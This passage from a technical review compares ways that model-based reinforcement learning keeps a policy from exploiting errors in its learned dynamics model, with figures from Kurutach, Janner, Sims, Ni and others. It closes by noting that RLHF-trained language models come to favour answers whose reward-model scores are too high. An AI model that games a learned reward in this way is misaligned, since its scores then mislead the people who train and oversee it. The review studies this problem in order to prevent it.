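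| Keep a unicycle upright | Simulated | About 30 seconds | Succeeded in about 93% of 1,000 tests |

The arm cost about $370, moved jerkily and had no sensors in its joints, so the agent had to locate the block with a camera. It learned a separate controller for each of five blocks, and all five shared the first random trial, so the total is 230 seconds instead of 250. Some of the unicycle's failures came from starting positions too extreme for its motors to correct.

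These trials show that the method is practical, but they did not test it without model uncertainty for comparison. A version with obstacles, in which collisions were penalised, gives more direct evidence of caution. The agent never hit an obstacle, even during training, because its early policies stayed well away while the model was uncertain. Schneider's cart behaved similarly, avoiding bad outcomes that were still possible under its model.

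### A trust region without an ensemble

Kurutach and colleagues used neural networks and tested on six simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. In each round, the agent collected 3,000 steps of real data (6,000 for the humanoid) and fitted an ensemble of networks to all the data so far. It then improved the policy with trust region policy optimization, which limited each update to an average KL divergence of 0.01. At each step of a rollout, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state.

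The full method needed about one hundredth as much real data to reach the same returns as model-free algorithms, which learn without a dynamics model. But its trials lasted only 100 or 200 steps instead of the standard 1,000, so model errors had less time to build up. Computing time ranged from about 10 hours for the simplest robot to four and a half days for Ant, and most of it went to fitting the networks.

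Several experiments changed one part of the method:

| Change | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update the policy without a trust region | One network | Worse learning than with the trust region |
| Calculate updates by differentiating through the model | One network | Less stable learning and much lower final returns |
| Use 1 network instead of 5, 10 or 20 | Trust region | Lower returns, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant |
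| Use the networks' average or median prediction at each step | Trust region and five networks | Returns on HalfCheetah fell late in training |

The trust region helped when there was only one network, but it was not enough by itself. On Swimmer, a simple swimming robot, the predicted return of an agent with one network rose during the policy search while its true return fell, although every update stayed within the trust region. These comparisons do not show how much the trust region adds to an ensemble.

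This experiment limited the size of each update but not the total change over a round, so it did not test the trust region that the theory calls for. Keeping the limit centred on the data-collecting policy might have given a better result, though it would also have restricted the search more.

The failure of the average prediction shows that using several networks is not enough if the policy search does not account for their disagreement. If half the networks predict that a robot will fall to the left and half that it will fall to the right, the average prediction may be that it stays upright. Choosing a network at random at each step keeps both falls in the simulated rollouts, so a policy scores well only if it avoids both. Using the same network for a whole rollout was also less reliable in these tests, because the policy could still overfit to some of the networks.

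### How a vote among models can fail

After every five updates, the agent applies the method's acceptance test by checking what share of its networks predict an improvement. The share must reach 70%, so with five networks, at least four must predict one.

Suppose that an update is harmful and that each of the five networks has a probability of 0.3 of wrongly predicting an improvement. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four are wrong is

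5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03

If the networks always make the same errors, the vote is no better than a single network, and the probability of a false pass is 0.3. Real ensembles probably fall between these extremes. The table includes a case in which all the networks are wrong together on one harmful update in ten and otherwise err independently, with each network's overall error rate still at 0.3.

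| Errors among the networks | False pass, 5 networks | False pass, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03 | 0.00004 |
| Partly shared | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Completely shared | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adding networks almost eliminates false passes caused by independent errors but does not reduce those caused by errors the networks share. Kurutach and colleagues trained networks with the same structure and data, varying only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Returns improved with up to 20 networks, which suggests that at least some of the errors were not shared. However, the extra networks also generated the rollouts, so the improvement did not come from the vote alone.

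Repeated testing raises the risk of a false pass, because the agent stops only after the policy has failed the test for 25 updates, or five tests. If every update is harmful and the test results are independent, the probability of at least one false pass in five tests is 0.14 when the networks' errors are independent and 0.83 when the networks share all their errors.

The agent should allow more than one failure before it stops, because good updates often fail too. If each network detects a real improvement with a probability of 0.7, at least four out of five do so only 53% of the time. Stopping at the first failure would therefore end the search after nearly half of all good updates, whereas five failures in a row would occur only about 2% of the time.

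These calculations probably overstate the vote's reliability, because they assume the update was chosen independently of the networks. The search adjusts the policy to do well in the same networks that vote on it, so harmful updates that reach the vote are more likely than other harmful updates to mislead several networks at once. A separate set of networks, used only for the vote, would avoid this direct selection, but it could still share errors that come from the data.

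Kurutach and colleagues also replaced the vote with a fixed number of updates, either 5 or 50, which worked well if the number suited the task. The vote's main advantage was that it performed well across tasks without anyone having to find the right number.

### Short rollouts without a limit on the policy

Janner and colleagues tested an alternative, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits the length of its branched rollouts instead of the size of policy updates. This keeps the simulated states fairly close to the data, but the policy may still choose unfamiliar actions in those states. Short rollouts therefore reduce the policy's opportunity to exploit model errors but do not remove it.

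MBPO learned much faster than earlier methods on the full 1,000-step tasks. It updates its policy with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. MBPO also learned faster than the algorithm of Luo and colleagues, which uses trust-region updates and starts its rollouts from the task's starting states. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that short rollouts are better than a trust region.

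A comparison on Hopper is more informative because it changed only the length of the rollouts:

| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
| Increasing from 1 to 15 steps during training | Best |
| 1 step throughout | Kept much of the benefit |
| 200 steps | Worse than shorter rollouts |
| 500 steps | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

Janner and colleagues considered the model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet shorter ones still trained better policies. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates for every real step, far more than model-free algorithms usually make. To check that the benefit came from the simulated data rather than the extra updates, the team gave soft actor-critic a similar number of updates without a model, and it learned only slightly faster.

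Predicted and true returns matched closely on Hopper, which suggests that the search did little to exploit the model there. This makes short rollouts a serious alternative to limiting the policy, but the experiment did not test them alone. MBPO also used an ensemble of networks, chose one at random for each step, and kept adding real data. Janner and colleagues credit the combination of an ensemble and short rollouts with preventing exploitation.

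A fixed rollout length also can't adapt to different parts of the environment. Three steps may be too many for a robot about to hit an obstacle and unnecessarily few for one walking on familiar ground. The user has to choose the length, or a schedule for increasing it, before knowing how accurate the model will be.

### Limiting the model's use by its uncertainty

Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, object to limits on policy distance for a more basic reason. An agent with an almost perfect model should be able to search among all policies, but such a limit would still keep it close to an old one. They also object that bounds based on the model's average error do not help the agent decide how to use a poor model. Early in training this error is likely to be large, but the model may already be useful in some situations.

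The objection is correct about the bounds, since Janner and colleagues' penalty grows with policy shift even if the model makes no errors on the old data. In practice, held-out data cannot show that the model is almost perfect for unfamiliar policies, so removing the limit is safe only if the agent has another way to detect the model's errors.

Pan and colleagues derive a bound that replaces policy distance with the model's error along the new policy's simulated rollouts. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.9 and the error is 0.01 at every step, the penalty is 1.8, no matter how far the policy has moved. But they acknowledge that this error cannot be measured from recorded data, so their algorithm, M2AC, uses disagreement between networks instead.

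M2AC ranks the simulated steps by uncertainty and trains the policy only on the most certain ones. It keeps half of the steps from one-step rollouts and a quarter from ten-step rollouts, where the share kept falls from about 45% at the first step to 5% at the last. It also subtracts a small uncertainty penalty from the reward of each step it keeps.

Ranking works even if the uncertainty estimates have the wrong scale, as long as their order is roughly right. Its weakness is that it keeps a fixed share of steps. M2AC keeps a quarter of a ten-step rollout whether the model is almost perfect or poor everywhere. So although it removes the limit on the policy, it still does not make full use of a perfect model.

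In experiments with the same network structures and training settings, M2AC and MBPO had similar returns with one-step rollouts. As rollouts lengthened to 4, 7 and 10 steps, MBPO's returns fell rapidly, while M2AC's held up and sometimes improved. This supports using uncertainty to select simulated data. It also supports Janner and colleagues' choice of short rollouts, since one-step rollouts needed no such selection in these tasks.

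The difference was larger when the researchers added random noise to the robots' actions. MBPO learned almost nothing on noisy versions of Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. M2AC did much better, though its returns there also fell as the rollouts got longer. These runs lasted only 25,000 real steps for HalfCheetah and 50,000 for Walker2d, so they show how well the methods learn from little data more than how well they eventually perform.

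Pan and colleagues tested parts of M2AC separately on the noisiest version of HalfCheetah. A penalty weight of 0.001 worked better than either no penalty or a weight of 0.01, so the penalty helped even after the algorithm had discarded the most uncertain steps. Continuing a rollout past an uncertain step and discarding only that step also worked better than stopping there. They attribute this to the greater variety of the simulated data. Lu and colleagues observed that errors jump at some steps and then often fall back, which may also explain the result.

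### A threshold that adapts to the model

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold instead of a ranking. Its algorithm, MACURA, builds on MBPO's short-rollout method but ends each rollout when the networks disagree too much. Rollouts can last up to ten steps where the model's uncertainty is low and may end at once where it is high. MACURA does not limit the policy or penalize uncertainty.

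The threshold adapts to the model during training:

1. Start many rollouts from recorded real states and measure the uncertainty of their first predictions.
2. Find the value that 95% of these uncertainties do not exceed.
3. Average this value over all rounds so far and multiply by a factor that the user chooses.

The model's first predictions serve as the standard because they start from real states, where the model should be most reliable. In a test on the simulated humanoid, the threshold was high early in training, when rough predictions were enough to improve a poor policy, and fell later, when further improvement required more precise predictions. Two fixed thresholds each made training unstable, but at different stages.

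MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, especially Ant and the humanoid, and often reached higher final returns than soft actor-critic. On the humanoid, replacing MACURA's threshold with a ranking like M2AC's lowered returns substantially, and replacing its uncertainty estimate with M2AC's caused training to break down.

M2AC's estimate measures how far one network's prediction is from the combined prediction of the others. Pan and colleagues found that it worked better than two alternatives on noisy HalfCheetah, but Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the estimate and the true error in most of their tests. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Pan and colleagues' test used only 25,000 real steps. An uncertainty estimate that works on one task may fail on another.

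A very strict threshold also made training unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues had expected problems from a loose threshold, which lets the policy exploit the model, but not from a strict one. They suggest that the simulated data became too narrow, so the networks that estimate the value of each action overfitted to that data. If so, a threshold that excludes nearly all model errors can still harm the policy by excluding too much useful data.

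In a June 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues review their group's later work, which adds the limit on a rollout's total uncertainty. When making predictions, the new method estimates only the environment's noise and tracks the disagreement between networks separately. Longer rollouts become practical because the disagreement no longer adds to their spread.

The group used this method to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that is hard to balance, to race. After each run, the agent refitted the model with the new data and trained the policy in many parallel rollouts on a computing cluster. After 11 minutes of real-world experience, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the robot. This shows that the whole method can work on fast, unstable hardware, but not how much the uncertainty limits contributed, because the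 conventional controller also differed from the learned policy in many other ways.

### Updates with a high probability of improvement

A method can also combine both safeguards in the policy update itself. Zhou, Li and Wang (2020), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, start from the probability that an update improves the policy. If the gain is normally distributed with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, this probability is

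Φ(m / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An update with a mean gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has about a 98% chance of being an improvement. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the chance is only 69%, although the expected gain is twice as large.

Their algorithm, POMBU, maximises m − αs rather than maximising this probability directly. The user chooses the weight α. With α = 1, the two updates score 0.5 and −2, so the algorithm selects the smaller but more certain gain.

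The calculation can be done separately for each action. Suppose the model estimates that an action is better than the policy's average by A, with an uncertainty of σ. Changing the action's probability raises the score only if |A| is greater than ασ. With α = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.8, an advantage of 2 justifies a change but an advantage of 0.5 does not. The policy can therefore change where the model is certain, but stays roughly the same where it is uncertain. If the uncertainty is zero everywhere, the penalty disappears, which partly answers Pan and colleagues' objection.

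POMBU still needs a separate limit on the size of each update. For small updates, halving every change in the action probabilities halves both the expected gain and its standard deviation, which reduces the possible loss but leaves the probability of improvement the same. The formulas for the gain are also accurate only near the old policy. POMBU's objective therefore does not reward changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

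To estimate σ, the algorithm adds each network's predicted reward to the estimated value of its predicted next state. The variance of these totals across the networks measures how much their disagreement at that step affects the estimated return. The algorithm then sums the variances over the rest of the rollout and takes the square root. If the variance is 0.04 at each of 25 steps, the sum is 1 and σ is also 1. Adding the variances treats the model's errors in different states as independent, so the algorithm, like PILCO, can understate the effect of an error that repeats.

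In two simple simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues divided the model's errors by the uncertainties that POMBU had estimated. The ratios roughly followed a standard normal distribution, so the estimates had about the right scale. They also report that POMBU learned faster and reached higher returns than existing policy optimisation algorithms on simulated robots. Those results average at least three training runs, which is few for methods whose results can vary considerably from run to run.

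### Caution and the next round of data

A search that avoids every uncertain or unsuccessful policy may collect data from which the model learns little. Kurutach and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced the vote among networks with a test of the true return. The true-return test did not work best, even though model errors cannot distort it. They concluded that it was too cautious because it stopped the search before the policy had moved far enough to explore, and the model then learned from poor data.

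To add variety, their normal method also changed the amount of randomness in the actions from trial to trial and slightly altered the policy's parameters while collecting data. The policy that gathered the data was therefore not exactly the one that had passed the vote.

Differences in exploration complicate the comparison of MACURA with MBPO and M2AC. In the main experiments, MACURA added random disturbances to its real actions, while MBPO and M2AC did not. The disturbances were related from one step to the next, so the robot kept trying similar changes for a while instead of jittering. On the humanoid, MACURA did substantially worse without this exploration, so the threshold alone cannot account for its whole advantage. When the disturbances were independent at each step, MBPO became unstable, whereas MACURA still learned well. Frauenknecht and colleagues take this as evidence that exploration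 is more useful when the agent can tell where its model is reliable.

POMBU penalises uncertainty when it updates the main policy, then trains separate, temporary policies with an uncertainty bonus to collect the next round of data.

On a real robot, exploration can also cause damage. The 2026 position paper describes a method in which one policy learns the task and another acts as a safety filter. Using rollouts simulated with the model, the filter learns to replace any action that would eventually lead to a failure or to states where the model is too uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues report about one hundredth as many failures as with methods that only limit the expected number or cost of failures. The filter offers no strict guarantee, because it learns from a finite number of rollouts and depends on the model's uncertainty estimates. As new data make the model reliable in more states,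 the filter becomes less restrictive and the agent can gradually explore further.

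## Training experiments on fixed data sets

Offline reinforcement learning is a harder test of both safeguards because the data set is fixed. No new data can reveal a model error, so the policy search can keep exploiting it for thousands of updates.

Small steps also protect less, because the policy shift can keep adding up. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, derive a limit on how far a search can drift if a trust region holds in every state:

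policy shift ≤ √(D/2) + T√(δ/2)

D is the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the data-collecting policy and the policy from which the search starts. δ is the KL limit on each update, and T is the number of updates. At δ = 0.05, the value used for three of the four simulated robots, each update can add 0.16 to the total variation distance. The offline search made 6,250 updates, but the formula no longer limits the policy after seven, even if the search starts from a perfect copy of the data-collecting policy, because the total variation distance can never exceed 1.

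The agent therefore needs another way to keep the policy where the model is accurate. It can use the model's uncertainty or stay close to a fixed reference policy, such as one trained to imitate the recorded behaviour.

### MOPO and MOReL with and without their safeguards

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each predicted reward, on D4RL, a public collection of offline data sets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. For each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) they used four kinds of data:

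- Random: an untrained policy produced the data.
- Medium: a partly trained policy produced them.
- Mixed: the data are everything an agent recorded while it was learning, up to a set level of performance.
- Medium-expert: half the data come from a fully trained policy and half from a partly trained or random one.

MOPO is largely MBPO, the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, with a penalty added. Running MBPO on the same data is therefore close to running MOPO without the penalty, though a few other details differ. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots and includes a policy that only imitates the recorded actions.

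| Data | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 data sets. The exception was Hopper with medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and a policy trained to imitate the data scored 112. MOPO's theoretical guarantee does not cover the uncertainty estimate it uses in practice.

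Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which the agent had to behave differently from the recorded data. In one, they took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the rewards to favour jumping. In the other, they took recordings of the four-legged Ant running and changed the rewards to favour running 30 degrees off the original course.

| Task | Best recorded trial | Best model-free method | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
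|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

Unlike MOPO, the best model-free methods tested penalised distance from the data-collecting policy, which is a handicap when the task requires new behaviour. On the jumping task, the model was useful even in MBPO, which has no penalty, though MBPO's returns varied much more between training runs than MOPO's. On the Ant task, MBPO failed almost completely.

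MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, sends the agent to a HALT state when its networks' predictions differ too much. They report an average score of 64.4 on the same 12 D4RL data sets, against 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL's lead came from Hopper and Walker2d, while MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah data sets. The methods also differ in how they search for a policy, so these scores do not show that a threshold is better than a penalty.

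In a more informative test, they ran the same policy search in a learned model without the HALT safeguard. The search used the natural policy gradient, a forerunner of trust region policy optimization that measures each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It worked well at first, often matching the best model-free methods, but after a few hundred updates the true returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly. With HALT, the true returns rose almost steadily, and the return in the modified model never went far above the true one.

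One would expect this if small steps only delay model exploitation. It also suggests stopping the search early, which would be simple except that an offline agent cannot measure its true return, and its predicted return would probably keep rising after the true return had begun to fall.

### Starting from an imitation of the data

BREMEN, the algorithm of Matsushima and colleagues, has no uncertainty penalty and no threshold. On a fixed data set it works as follows:

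1. Train five networks to predict the next state.
2. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions.
3. Start the search from this imitation, with some added randomness.
4. Improve the policy with trust region policy optimization on rollouts of 250 or 1,000 steps, drawing each step from a randomly chosen network.

The anchor is only a starting point. Once the search begins, nothing pulls the policy back towards the imitation.

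Matsushima and colleagues compared BREMEN with an offline version of Kurutach and colleagues' algorithm, which also uses an ensemble and a trust region but does not start from a policy trained by imitation. The table shows average returns after training on a million recorded steps.

| Robot | Policy that produced the data | Imitation | Ensemble and trust region | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,191 | 1,321 | 1,258 | 3,328 |
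| HalfCheetah | 4,126 | 4,281 | 1,804 | 8,055 |
| Hopper | 1,128 | 1,341 | 518 | 2,058 |
| Walker2d | 1,376 | 1,421 | 211 | 2,346 |

On three of the four robots, policy search with a model ensemble and a trust region produced a policy much worse than the one that had collected the data. A policy with random initial parameters is already far from the data, and small updates do not bring it closer. When the same kind of search started from a policy trained to imitate the data, it improved on the data-collecting policy by 70% or more. With only 50,000 recorded steps, BREMEN still outperformed the imitation policy on every robot, though only slightly on Ant.

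BREMEN's policy stayed close to the data-collecting policy in KL divergence during the search, which helps explain this result, although the formula above would have let it move any distance. The model's error also tended to grow less than in versions without the imitation. Matsushima and colleagues also tested versions with an explicit penalty on KL divergence from the imitated policy. Those policies moved farther away, and they concluded that the penalty was unnecessary. However, the versions with the penalty did not start from the imitated policy, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would help a search that did.

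BREMEN comes closer than MOPO or MOReL to testing small policy updates alone, but these comparisons vary the starting policy while keeping the step size fixed. They are therefore better evidence for the benefit of the starting policy than for that of the trust region.

Anchoring a policy to the data can also lower its return when the behaviour in the data is poor. On Ant, with data from a random policy, BREMEN's return was 905, compared with 2,221 for the version without imitation. On four noisy data sets for Walker2d, BREMEN's returns ranged from 1,161 to 2,073, while a model-free method that penalises distance from the data reached about 3,000. The model's error was relatively large on Walker2d, which Matsushima and colleagues suggest as a possible reason, and BREMEN had no way to detect that error.

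MOReL's returns on similar data were higher for Hopper (3,642) and Walker2d (3,709) but lower for HalfCheetah (6,028). The two teams used somewhat different reward functions, so the comparison is rough.

Matsushima and colleagues designed BREMEN mainly for cases where an agent may collect new data only a few times, because each new policy needs a safety check before use. They allowed 5 to 10 rounds of 100,000 or 200,000 real steps, whereas Kurutach and colleagues' algorithm normally collects data in 100 to 300 rounds. After each round, BREMEN fitted a new imitation to the latest data and restarted the search from it. This brings the policy shift back close to zero at the start of each round, as the theory of small steps requires. BREMEN learned all four tasks from scratch, while most other methods made little progress under the same limit.

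### When a perfect model makes things worse

If uncertainty penalties work by protecting the search from model errors, an agent with a perfect model should not need them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The uncertainty was then zero, so the penalty was too.

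The table averages their scores over three data sets for each robot. MOBILE was the strongest penalty method at the time. RAVL is their own method, explained below.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

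With a perfect model, the agent learned almost nothing on Walker2d. Its score fell by about 70% on Hopper and by much less on HalfCheetah, so the claim that existing methods completely fail with the true dynamics is too strong for HalfCheetah. Without a penalty, MOBILE is the same algorithm as MOPO and other penalty methods that share the procedure, so Sims and colleagues count the result as a failure of all of them.

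The fault lies in how these methods estimate long-term return from short rollouts. They train a value network, Q, to estimate the return that follows each state and action, and they update it one step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The new estimate for state s relies on the current estimate for the next state, s′. This works only if s′ is also updated at some point. Some states can appear only as the last state of a rollout. The agent never takes an action there, so nothing corrects their estimates. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

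Suppose a robot on a line can move up to 1 metre per step, all recorded states lie between 0 and 2 metres, and each rollout lasts three steps. The robot can reach 5 metres only on the last step. If the value network wrongly assigns that position a value of 1,000, training does not correct the error. With γ = 0.99, the position one step before it then gets a value of at least 990, and the one before that at least 980. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it learns to head for 5 metres whatever the real rewards are. An agent that could run its policy in the environment would continue past 5 metres and collect data showing that the value is wrong.

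Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics. They used 10-step rollouts, while a full trial lasts 30 steps. The trained policy ignored the rewards and moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

They also checked whether exploited model errors could explain why unpenalised methods fail with a learned model. On the benchmark robots, the estimated values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a value that large would require a predicted reward of about 10⁸ at every step. The agent's rewards in the model averaged between 2 and 5 per step and were no higher than the true ones, so model exploitation cannot explain the growth.

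RAVL replaces the penalty for uncertainty in the model's next prediction with conservative estimates of long-term value. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates. This gives edge-of-reach states low values, because the estimates differ most at states whose values were never directly trained.

Replacing RAVL's learned model with the true dynamics, with one setting retuned, raised its average score over the nine data sets from about 94 to 96. This suggests that on these tasks, the learned model's errors lowered the score of an agent with reliable value estimates by only about 2 points.

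Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had mostly been addressing the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages edge-of-reach states. The correlations between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three data sets, so the penalty is at best a crude detector of edge-of-reach states. This accidental effect could plausibly explain MOPO's advantage over MBPO, but the correlations alone do not establish that it does.

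In a further test on Walker2d with medium-expert data, the researchers created models of intermediate accuracy by blending the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight. Improving the model could therefore make the policy much worse.

The finding applies to methods that combine short rollouts with a value network of this kind, so it does not apply equally to every experiment in this section. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the MOReL paper claims its method does not need severely shortened rollouts. BREMEN's rollouts last 250 or 1,000 steps. With long rollouts, few states can be reached only at the last step, so the edge-of-reach problem is a less likely reason for the falling returns in MOReL's test without HALT or for the failure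 of a trust region without imitation. Those experiments are still the better evidence that offline searches exploit model errors.

Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that models for the main offline benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that harder environments may have both problems at once. In tasks where the agent sees only camera images, combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty improved their results.

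### Averaging over models instead of penalising

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, presents the most direct challenge to penalties. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over an ensemble of 100 models, much as PILCO averages over plausible functions. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during a trial which model fits the real environment and adapt.

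The NEUBAY paper illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The recorded data contain only plays of machine A, which pays out half the time. The models agree about A but disagree strongly about B. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays A. NEUBAY instead tries B for a while and then settles on the better machine.

Suppose a trial has 100 plays and the agent with a memory can judge B after trying it ten times. If B pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times and the penalised agent about 50. If B pays out 10% of the time, they win about 46 and 50 times respectively. Exploring therefore risks little and may gain a lot, provided that a bad play does little harm and the agent can recover from it. The agent with a memory does collect new data during the trial, although its training uses none.

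Removing the penalty brings back the problem that Sims and colleagues identified, and Ni and colleagues solve it with long rollouts. Chaining the one-step updates along a rollout of H steps gives

estimated value = discounted rewards predicted over H steps + γᴴ × (estimated value of the last state)

With γ = 0.99, the uncorrected value of the last state has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. Long rollouts therefore replace errors in the value network with errors in the model, which helps only if the model is good enough. NEUBAY keeps one model for the whole rollout and uses a network design that prevents predicted states from growing without limit.

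NEUBAY also stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It therefore still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust the model, but does not lower a policy's score for reaching the limit. In most tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

This threshold mattered more than anything else Ni and colleagues varied. When they lowered it to the 90th percentile of the recorded data, the rollouts became short, the estimated values became far too high, and the average D4RL score for the robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. This agrees with Sims and colleagues' finding that short rollouts without a penalty fail. However, MACURA's 95% threshold worked well for an agent that kept collecting data.

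The policy's memory contributed less on those tasks, where the average without it was 75.8. Most of NEUBAY's success with the D4RL robots therefore came from the long rollouts rather than from adapting during a trial.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets. Its average score on the D4RL robot tasks was close to that of the best penalised method (80.1 against 83.6), but it fell further behind on three other groups of tasks. For an ant-like robot navigating a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them. The table shows how often it was among the best methods, including statistical ties.

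| Type of data | Data sets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

With low-quality data, a penalised agent tends to stay too close to the recorded behaviour, which is not worth following. With varied data, the models are accurate over a wide region, so the agent needs less caution. The poor results come from data in which a competent policy does nearly the same thing every time. Ni and colleagues suggest that their ensemble may not represent the uncertainty well for such data.

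They also added a penalty to NEUBAY itself. The table shows average scores for several penalty weights, excluding tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, the same robots with less varied data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
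| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No penalty weight clearly improved the average score, but the comparison favours training without a penalty because the other settings were those that had worked best without one. The effect varied widely between data sets. On Hopper, the right weight raised the score from 54 to 106 with medium data. With random data, it raised the score from 25 to 48, the highest that any method had reached. These two gains needed different weights.

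### Data, tuning and benchmarks

Data quality explains much of the disagreement. Penalties and anchors work best when the recorded behaviour is competent, because staying near it is then already a reasonable policy. They help less when the data are poor. BREMEN's result for Ant with random data and NEUBAY's results with low-quality data fit this pattern.

However, safeguards cannot make up for information missing from the data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, its return fell from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant and from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper. MOPO's penalty helped more on medium data than on random data, but Yu and colleagues still considered medium data MOPO's weak point. They suspected that the recorded actions varied too little for the model to generalise.

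Tuning may matter as much as the choice of safeguard. MOPO averaged 36.7 in its original evaluation, but Ni and colleagues list it at 70.3 on the second version of the same benchmark, probably because of revised data and better settings. This 34-point increase is much larger than MOPO's original 13-point lead over MBPO, and larger than the gaps between most recent methods. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence about which safeguard works better.

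Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by running finished policies in the true environment, as their competitors commonly do. An agent in a real offline problem lacks the information this provides. A penalty is clearly useful on some data sets when its weight can be chosen for each one after seeing the true returns, but NEUBAY's results suggest that a penalty with a single weight fixed in advance brings little or no gain on average and can do serious harm. BREMEN depends on a similar choice, since Matsushima and colleagues searched over step sizes from 0.001 to 1.0 and over rollout lengths.

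The benchmarks probably make model exploitation look less serious than it would be elsewhere. Their robots move in simulators whose dynamics a network can learn accurately from a million steps, so a policy search has few large errors to exploit over a short rollout. The choice of robot also affects the result. A trial ends when Hopper or Walker2d falls, so a bad policy loses all later reward, but HalfCheetah's trials always run to the end. This may be partly why HalfCheetah's results suffered least in Sims and colleagues' test, and a study that used only HalfCheetah could have missed the problem.

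These comparisons rank methods by average return, but caution is partly meant to prevent bad outcomes. On Walker2d with medium data, NEUBAY averaged 106 and MOBILE 88, but the standard deviation between training runs was 23 for NEUBAY and about 1 for MOBILE. Someone who can train many policies and test them in a simulator would prefer NEUBAY here, but someone who has to train one policy and run it on a real machine might not. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

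## Experiments with learned reward models in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human preferences, raises the same problem with a different kind of learned model. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model is the policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons cover answers that earlier models wrote, so the scores are least reliable for new kinds of answers, and training again favours answers whose scores are too high.

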